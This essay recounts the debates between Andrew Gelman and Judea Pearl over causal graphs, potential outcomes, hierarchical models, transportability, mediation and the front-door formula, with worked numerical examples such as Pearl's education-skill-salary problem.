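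The bias from treating a small effect as zero depends on where that effect is in the graph. In a standardised linear model, ignoring a confounder with arrows of strength 0.05 into treatment and outcome produces a bias of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Suppose instead that the vouchers raise the dose by 0.2 but also have a direct effect of 0.02 on the outcome, which the graph omits. An instrumental-variables estimate divides the vouchers' effect on the outcome by their effect on the dose, so the error is 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. A graph shows which effects an estimate assumes are zero, but the researcher still has to work out how sensitive the estimate is to each assumption.

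Gelman's essay was more favourable to Pearl than this objection suggests. In it he made a point that Pearl had spent the previous July urging him to make, that researchers without a formal structure risk mistakes, including when they decide whether to adjust for particular pre-treatment variables in the presence of unobserved confounders.

### Taking a result to another city

Gelman's next long exchange was with Elias Bareinboim, a PhD student who wrote papers with Pearl. Gelman published it in July 2012 as *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*. Bareinboim asked how a Bayesian would write down the assumption that, for example, seat-belt use is correlated with the treatment but does not affect it. Gelman answered that the assumption goes into the model of the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. Bareinboim said this sounded like a nightmare. By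 his count, n binary variables give 2ⁿ potential outcomes with 2^(2ⁿ) possible combinations, or 65,536 for four variables. Gelman replied that he starts with simple models and complicates them as needed.

They then turned to transportability, Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of when researchers can use an effect found in one population to calculate the effect in another. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug raises recovery by 0.10 among the young and 0.30 among the old. Half the city's people are old, so the average effect is 0.20. In a second city 80% are old. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the average effect in the second is

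0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26.

In general, with Z for age and an asterisk for the second city, the transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

This is also poststratification. The formula makes the substantial assumption that the age-specific effects are the same in both cities. The statistician Keith O'Rourke noted in the comments that researchers who combine trials rarely see age-specific results. For yes-or-no outcomes, they usually hope that the ratio of treated to untreated rates is constant, rather than the difference between them.

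Gelman would use a hierarchical model, which allows the effect to vary between cities. Suppose a small trial in the second city gives an estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, and that effects in cities like this one vary around 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Partial pooling weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

(0.10/0.10² + 0.26/0.05²) / (1/0.10² + 1/0.05²) = 114/500 ≈ 0.23.

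Partial pooling lets the analyst use the local trial, which the transport formula alone does not. But the estimate depends heavily on the variation between cities, which Gelman called the key parameter. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the estimate would be 0.13. Two cities provide very little information about the standard deviation, so the analyst must get it from other studies or from a prior. The analyst also needs a reason to centre the model on the age-corrected figure of 0.26. Without the correction, the centre would be 0.20 and the pooled estimate 0.18.

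Bareinboim wanted someone to try hierarchical modelling on an example from one of his papers with Pearl, in which Z is reading ability. The difficulty in such a case is that reading ability may affect neither treatment nor recovery and serve only as a marker of age, which nobody has recorded. Suppose that in the first city 20% of the young and 80% of the old read poorly. Half of all its residents are then poor readers, and the drug's effect is 0.26 among them and 0.14 among good readers. In the second city, 68% of residents read poorly. Reweighting by reading ability gives

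0.68 × 0.26 + 0.32 × 0.14 ≈ 0.22.

This is wrong under either of two simple explanations for the difference. If the second city has the same mix of ages but worse schools, the effect there is still 0.20, and the researcher should not reweight. If its schools are the same but 80% of its residents are old, the effect is 0.26. The trial results and the reading scores are identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim mark on the graph where the two populations differ. If the mark is on reading ability, the researcher should carry over 0.20 unchanged, but if it is on age, the available data do not determine the answer.

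A hierarchical model with reading ability as a predictor would not reveal this by itself. An analyst who included both explanations would get a posterior spread between 0.20 and 0.26, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it. Bareinboim made this point about unidentified effects in general. Gelman maintained that results from one population can always be used to estimate an effect in a related one, and he has a point here too, because that range may be all a health department needs. The graph shows why the range exists and that measuring age would remove it.

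The economist James Heckman asked Pearl a similar question that December. When economists find that a new population differs from the old one, they re-estimate the parameters that differ and keep the rest, and Heckman asked why that was not enough. Pearl answered that what needs re-estimating depends on the causal story behind the two distributions. Gelman did not really dispute this. In 2016 he called partial pooling "orthogonal" to causal inference and said he had never meant it as a competitor to Pearl's framework.

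The long comment thread on the 2012 post was mostly about where graphs come from. A commenter named Jared agreed that it is easier to see from a graph which variables to adjust for, but said that the hard part is coming up with the graph, and that neither framework helps with this. Bareinboim replied that a researcher who knows nothing can always defend a graph that connects every variable to every other, though such a graph is useless for inference. Another commenter, Matt, correctly objected that even this graph involves assumptions, because it cannot contain loops. A graph without loops puts the variables in a causal order.

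Pearl joined near the end to advertise a tutorial, which he said would use graphs and counterfactuals together to solve problems that neither could solve alone. His last slide read "I TOLD YOU CAUSALITY IS SIMPLE". Matt found the slides very useful for problems with five to ten variables whose graph is fairly well known, but thought that most research questions were not like that. Bareinboim had reported in *A note posted by Elias Bareinboim* (2012) that he could not understand Gelman's method, probably because Gelman gave no examples.

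### The 2014 remark and the post on mediation

In 2014 Gelman wrote that a forward-looking statistician could do causal inference in the 21st century "without understanding graphical models". Pearl quoted this in *Are economists smarter than epidemiologists* (2014) as a lingering symptom of an "arrow-phobic culture". Pearl's post was mainly a reply to the economist Guido Imbens, who did not think graphs added much to a simple problem with an instrument. Pearl said that economists could not identify the testable implications of their own assumptions without graphs.

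Gelman's remark is true as he worded it, and his own work on incumbency is an example. He was not advising others to avoid graphs, and in *Causal inference* (2019) he said they can be useful. But the remark leaves out what such a statistician might miss. Bareinboim had offered a fairer division of labour in 2012. He thought potential outcomes were better for defining a research question and for algebraic proofs with fewer than five variables, and graphs were better for examining assumptions, finding their testable implications and handling larger problems.

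Gelman's 2016 post was about mediation, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate outcome. As a student, he got the impression that causal inference could and should treat the process under study as a black box. By then he thought that understanding the mechanism helped, and he agreed with Pearl that a substantive model was generally important. He proposed to model all the outcomes jointly and consider interventions at different points in the system, which he thought was consistent with Pearl's view "although in different language".

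Pearl at first called the proposal "diametrically opposed" to current thinking about mediation. A hypothetical example shows why. A drug lowers blood pressure in half of all patients, and only those patients recover. Nobody recovers without treatment. In a second experiment, doctors lower everyone's blood pressure through diet, and again half the patients recover. Low blood pressure may cure only the patients who respond to the drug, in which case the drug's whole effect passes through blood pressure. Or it may cure only the other patients, while the drug cures its responders by another route, in which case none of the effect passes through blood pressure. Both experiments would give the same results in either case, including the same joint distribution of blood pressure and recovery. Giving everyone both treatments would distinguish these two cases, since half the patients would recover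 in the first and all of them in the second. In general, though, mediation depends on what would happen if a patient took the drug but her blood pressure stayed at the level it would have had without the drug, and no experiment can observe that directly.

Gelman replied that he had been thinking in terms of potential outcomes all along, and that "substantive modeling assumptions" could supply what experiments did not. Pearl accepted this and wrote that they had reached "total conceptual agreement". Later in the thread, another commenter suggested that Pearl considered Gelman's techniques invalid. Pearl said he had never understood the techniques, because Gelman "refrains from discussing toy problems".

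## The Book of Why and the demand for a worked toy problem

The next argument, in January 2019, centred on toy problems. Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie had published *The Book of Why*, a popular account of causal inference and its history, and sent Gelman a copy. Gelman (2019) reviewed it on 8 January in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, beginning with a point of strong agreement. The book is about which variables affect which, while statistical models are mostly about how much, and researchers need both. He agreed that statistics courses say too little about where assumptions come from. He added that statisticians who do write about assumptions often pick the least important ones, such as the distribution of a regression's error term. He also called the book's examples "great" and singled out its discussions of smoking and cancer.

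Gelman disliked how the book describes statisticians. It says that statistics "became a model-blind data reduction enterprise", which he called "bullshit" because he had been using models for 30 years on subjects from politics to toxicology. The book also says that the problem of differences between populations would once have "appeared hopeless". Gelman answered that statisticians already had interactions, poststratification and multilevel models for it. The book's acknowledgments thank three sociologists for bringing social science into "the age of causation", which Gelman thought insulted everyone who had worked on causation before them. One of the three, Stephen Morgan, wrote in the comments that he would not claim any such thing.

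The publisher promoted the book by saying that scientists "now have the ability" to answer questions such as whether a drug cured an illness. Gelman said they could already do so. Pearl replied that they had done it by trial and error, without mathematical analysis. That is a reasonable claim about who formalised the questions, but the publisher's wording implied that scientists had only recently become able to answer them.

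Gelman also listed two apparent errors in the book. It reproduces Francis Galton's graph of children's heights against the average height of their parents, but describes this average as the father's height. A caption contrasts the Latin square, a layout in which each treatment appears once in every row and column of a field, with a randomised design, although experimenters choose which Latin square to use at random.

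### Where the causal assumptions are

Pearl replied on 9 January that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary" and that he had never got Gelman to solve a toy problem from beginning to end. He reprinted the exchange, with added remarks, in *More on Gelman’s views of causal inference* (Pearl, 2019).

In his review, Gelman asked Pearl to recognise that hierarchical models, interactions, poststratification and machine learning solve real causal problems. Pearl refused, saying these tools cannot represent causal assumptions. He described hierarchical models as based on sets and subsets, and machine learning as curve fitting. He said interactions do nothing until a researcher represents them in a model, and poststratification is valid only once someone has used causal knowledge to decide what to stratify on.

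Pearl's description of hierarchical models is too narrow. A commenter called ojm pointed out that they are built on conditional independence and that scientists use them to combine physical theory with data. But an example Gelman gave in the same thread supports Pearl's general point. A model of an educational experiment might predict a test score from the treatment and an earlier score. Gelman said the treatment's arrow is causal and the earlier score's is not. The two terms look alike in the regression equation, so a reader has to know about the experiment to tell which one is causal.

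Gelman replied, "We are in agreement." He had used "the apparatus of statistics" to mean probability models together with the assumptions that connect them to causes, such as those in Imbens and Rubin's textbook. He wrote that causal inference needs both, and that statistics courses spend much more time on the models. Pearl called this "a great relief". Pearl had already acknowledged that potential outcomes go beyond ordinary statistical vocabulary, so part of the disagreement was about what the word "statistics" covers.

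Pearl then split the work into three steps: stating the assumptions, identification and estimation. He complained that many economists who use potential outcomes skip identification. He repeated his old objection that they simply assume ignorability, and added that this leaves them unable to answer questions that need a longer derivation.

Pearl also attributed this habit to Gelman, with little basis. Gelman had written that identification was "worth its own books", and Pearl thought he wanted it moved out of the way into separate books. When Gelman said that the methods he had learned had helped with many applied problems, Pearl suggested that people in Gelman's circles thought they could make progress without identification. Gelman corrected both readings in a postscript to the review, writing that the methods he had learned included identification and that his textbook with Jennifer Hill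 has three chapters on causal inference. Pearl did agree to stop describing Gelman as frightened.

### Education, skill and salary

On 13 January Pearl posed what he called "the simplest causal problem possible". In it, education affects skill, and skill alone determines salary. A researcher has perfect measurements of all three and wants to know the effect of education on salary. Pearl asked how users of potential outcomes would solve it, and later wrote that nobody had even tried.

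He gave no numbers, so suppose that 80% of educated people and 30% of others are skilled, and that skilled people earn $60,000 and unskilled people earn $40,000. The average salary is then 0.8 × $60,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 = $56,000 with education and 0.3 × $60,000 + 0.7 × $40,000 = $46,000 without it, so the effect of education is $10,000. Adjusting for skill, which is an intermediate outcome, gives an estimate of $0 because everyone with the same skill earns the same salary.

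The problem's graph is Education → Skill → Salary, with no direct arrow from education to salary and no outside cause shared by any two of the variables. No arrow points into education, so there is no back-door path to block, and the unadjusted comparison is correct.

For the version in potential outcomes, let Z(x) be the skill a person would have with education x, and Y(x, z) the salary they would earn with education x and skill z. The assumptions are:

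- Y(0, z) = Y(1, z) for every person and every level of skill, which replaces the missing arrow.
- Education, the pair Z(0) and Z(1), and the salaries Y(x, z) are independent of one another, which replaces the missing common causes.

These give 56 and 46 again. They also show why adjusting for skill goes wrong. Skilled people without education all earn 60. But at least five in eight of the skilled people with education would be unskilled without it, and would earn 40. So within the skilled group, education is related to what people would earn without it, which violates ignorability.

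### The front-door formula

The problem becomes harder if education and salary have a hidden common cause. Suppose half of all people have well-connected families, which raises their salaries by 10 whatever their skill. Of these people 80% get an education, compared with 20% of everyone else. Connections do not affect skill except through education. The researcher sees only this:

| Education | Skilled | Share of people | Average salary |
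|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 68 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 48 |
| No | Yes | 15% | 62 |
| No | No | 35% | 42 |

Educated people now earn 64 on average and the others 48, so the plain comparison gives 16. Adjusting for skill gives 6. The true effect is still 10, and the researcher cannot adjust for connections because nobody recorded them.

Pearl's front-door formula gets around this by estimating the two links of the chain separately:

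E(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ E(Y | x′, z) P(x′).

The inner sum gives the average salary at each level of skill, adjusted for education to block the path through family connections. Half of all people are educated, so the averages are (68 + 62)/2 = 65 for skilled people and (48 + 42)/2 = 45 for unskilled people. The outer sum weights these averages by how common skill is at each level of education. The result is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 45 = 61 with education and 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 45 = 51 without it, a difference of 10.

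In the potential outcomes framework, only the independence assumption changes. Education may now be related to the salaries Y(x, z), but Z(0) and Z(1) must still be independent of education and those salaries taken together.

### Imbens's reply

Pearl wrote that he had "yet to meet" a user of potential outcomes who could formulate the chain, let alone solve it. He added that they were capable of it but had learned to assume ignorability instead of translating their knowledge into assumptions. His own textbook, *Causality*, treats the problem in both notations, so his complaint was about researchers' habits.

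Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, highly recommended *The Book of Why* in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), but argued that potential outcomes suit most economic problems better. He writes the missing arrow from an instrument to the outcome as an equality between potential outcomes, as in the education problem. He also describes his 2016 work with Susan Athey and others on surrogates, early outcomes that stand in for a later one. Their graph adds background variables to Pearl's chain. They combine an experiment that records the treatment and the surrogate with a second sample that records the surrogate and the final outcome. With the numbers above, an experiment would show that education raises the share of skilled people by 50 percentage points and a separate survey would show that skill is worth 20, so the effect of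 education would be half of 20, or 10.

So at least one prominent user of potential outcomes had worked on this structure before Pearl posed it. Pearl has a better case on larger graphs. Imbens grants that few economists could work out whether an effect is identified in a complicated graph. But he says they rarely need to, because they look for settings that reduce to a familiar design.

He also gives an example favouring his own notation. Suppose random vouchers raise the share of patients who take a drug from 30% to 50%, and raise recovery from 60% to 64%. If nobody refuses the drug because they received a voucher, the drug raises recovery by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, among the patients whom the vouchers persuaded to take it. That condition is easy to write in potential outcomes, but an ordinary graph does not show it. Pearl and Mackenzie acknowledge that instruments can provide information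 "beyond the do-calculus".

Imbens mainly doubted whether the front-door formula's assumptions ever hold. He knew of no application in economics that explicitly used it. Pearl's usual example, which appears in his 2009 draft, concerns smoking and tar, with a gene as the hidden confounder. The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might also affect tar, that smoking might cause cancer other than through tar, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens added that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. Pearl and Mackenzie did not defend the example and deferred to cancer specialists, but they thought the method might one day compete with randomised trials. Imbens was unconvinced because, although researchers can randomise an instrument, no design guarantees that the intermediate variable and the outcome have no hidden common cause.

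The same doubts apply to education. If employers pay 3 more for a diploma regardless of skill, the true effect is 13, but the front-door formula still gives 10. That is closer than the 19 from the plain comparison, but a researcher who did not know about the diploma premium could not tell. Economists studying the effect of education on earnings have instead used instruments such as a person's quarter of birth or distance from a college, or have compared twins. Imbens's challenge to researchers who use graphs was to find new strategies for questions like this one.

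### Why Gelman declined

Gelman never worked the problem. He told readers that earlier discussions of toy problems with Pearl had "gone in circles" and exhausted him. Pearl had once asked him how to generalize a result from Los Angeles to New York, and Gelman had replied that he had never worked on such a case and referred Pearl to his books and articles. Gelman considered himself a practitioner of causal inference more than a researcher on it. He had toy problems of his own, including a causal one in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, and was not particularly interested in Pearl's. When a commenter named Terry complained of a "cat-and-mouse back and forth", Gelman denied it and said that he and Pearl could each solve the problems that seemed important to them.

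These are fair reasons not to spend time on someone else's examples, but the chain takes only a few lines in either notation. Working through it would have shown how Gelman states and uses the assumptions Pearl thought were missing.

A toy problem is useful for refuting a general rule. If a method gives 0 when the answer is 10, even with three variables, perfect measurements and unlimited data, a larger study will not correct the error. According to one commenter, an online course by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán uses simple graphs this way to show which experts were right in real disputes.

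But the person who invents a toy problem also decides which arrows are missing, and in applied work that decision is usually the hardest to justify. Toy problems also leave out estimation. If a survey covered 100 people in the same proportions as the table, and salaries within each group had a standard deviation of 15, the front-door estimate would have a standard error of about 2.5 and a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15. With many occupations or regions, some groups would contain only a few people, and partial pooling would help. Imbens thought the literature on graphs had too few worked applications of this kind, and that its toy models sometimes looked like "a set of solutions in search of problems".

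### The hypothetical experiment

In his June 2019 post *Causal inference*, Gelman responded to editors of respiratory, sleep and critical care journals who recommended drawing causal graphs. He preferred to start from a hypothetical controlled experiment and then ask how the observational study differs from it. In the editors' example, a researcher studies whether exercise affects lung cancer and controls for smoking to close a back-door path. Gelman would imagine a trial that assigns people to different amounts of exercise, then look for pre-existing differences between people who exercise more and those who exercise less.

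He rightly pointed out that smoking affects lung cancer so strongly that even small errors in recording it could swamp any effect of exercise. Suppose that exercise does nothing, that smoking has effects of −0.3 on exercise and 0.5 on cancer in a standardised linear model, and that the records capture 80% of the variation in smoking. Adjusting for recorded smoking then leaves a bias of about −0.03, which makes exercise look slightly protective. A graph that separates smoking from recorded smoking would show that the confounding path is still open, but not how large the remaining bias is.

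Pearl objected in the comments that a researcher cannot tell from a list of differences between groups which ones to adjust for. One of them may be an instrument. Gelman had said that his approach did not imply using instruments as regression predictors, but a researcher cannot identify them from the imagined trial either.

Gelman's approach gives the right answer for the simple chain in the education problem. A trial would assign education before people acquired their skills, so skill would be an outcome and nobody would adjust for it. In the version with family connections, imagining the trial would reveal the confounding, but it would not lead an analyst to use skill to get around the problem. In the postscript where he called graphs useful, Gelman added that many methods that do not mention them can be seen as using them implicitly.

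### Statements since 2020

Pearl gave the interview *Causal inference* in June 2019, and *Observational Studies* published it in October 2022. He says in it that once identification has produced a formula, estimation "is no longer causal" and standard statistical methods can handle it. He also complains that only a handful of researchers have compared solutions to simple problems side by side in the two frameworks. Pearl does not name Gelman in the interview or in *Causal Inference (CI)* (Pearl, 2023), a review of 2022 posted on 4 January, where he calls the "graph-avoiding frameworks" of Rubin, Angrist, Imbens and Heckman most disappointing.

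In an October 2020 post about an article by the statistician Leo Breiman, Pearl linked to Gelman's reflections on the article without commenting on them. Pearl argued that once a causal model has dealt with identification, researchers can safely leave prediction to algorithms that nobody can interpret. This is close to the division of labour Gelman had praised in his review.

They disagreed again in May 2022, when Gelman wrote in a post that "causal", like "error term", is something people say when they are not trying to model the process. Pearl called the post "not only strange, but wrong". He quoted Gelman as saying that causal inference is about combining individual effects into averages, and that anyone with a direct model of individual effects can just fit it. Pearl replied that he used "causal" when he *was* trying to model the process, and that statisticians and "causal inference folks"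 seemed to mean different things by the term. A model of how the body absorbs a drug would be causal in Pearl's sense, whereas Gelman's post suggests reserving the word for studies that estimate the drug's average effect without such a model.
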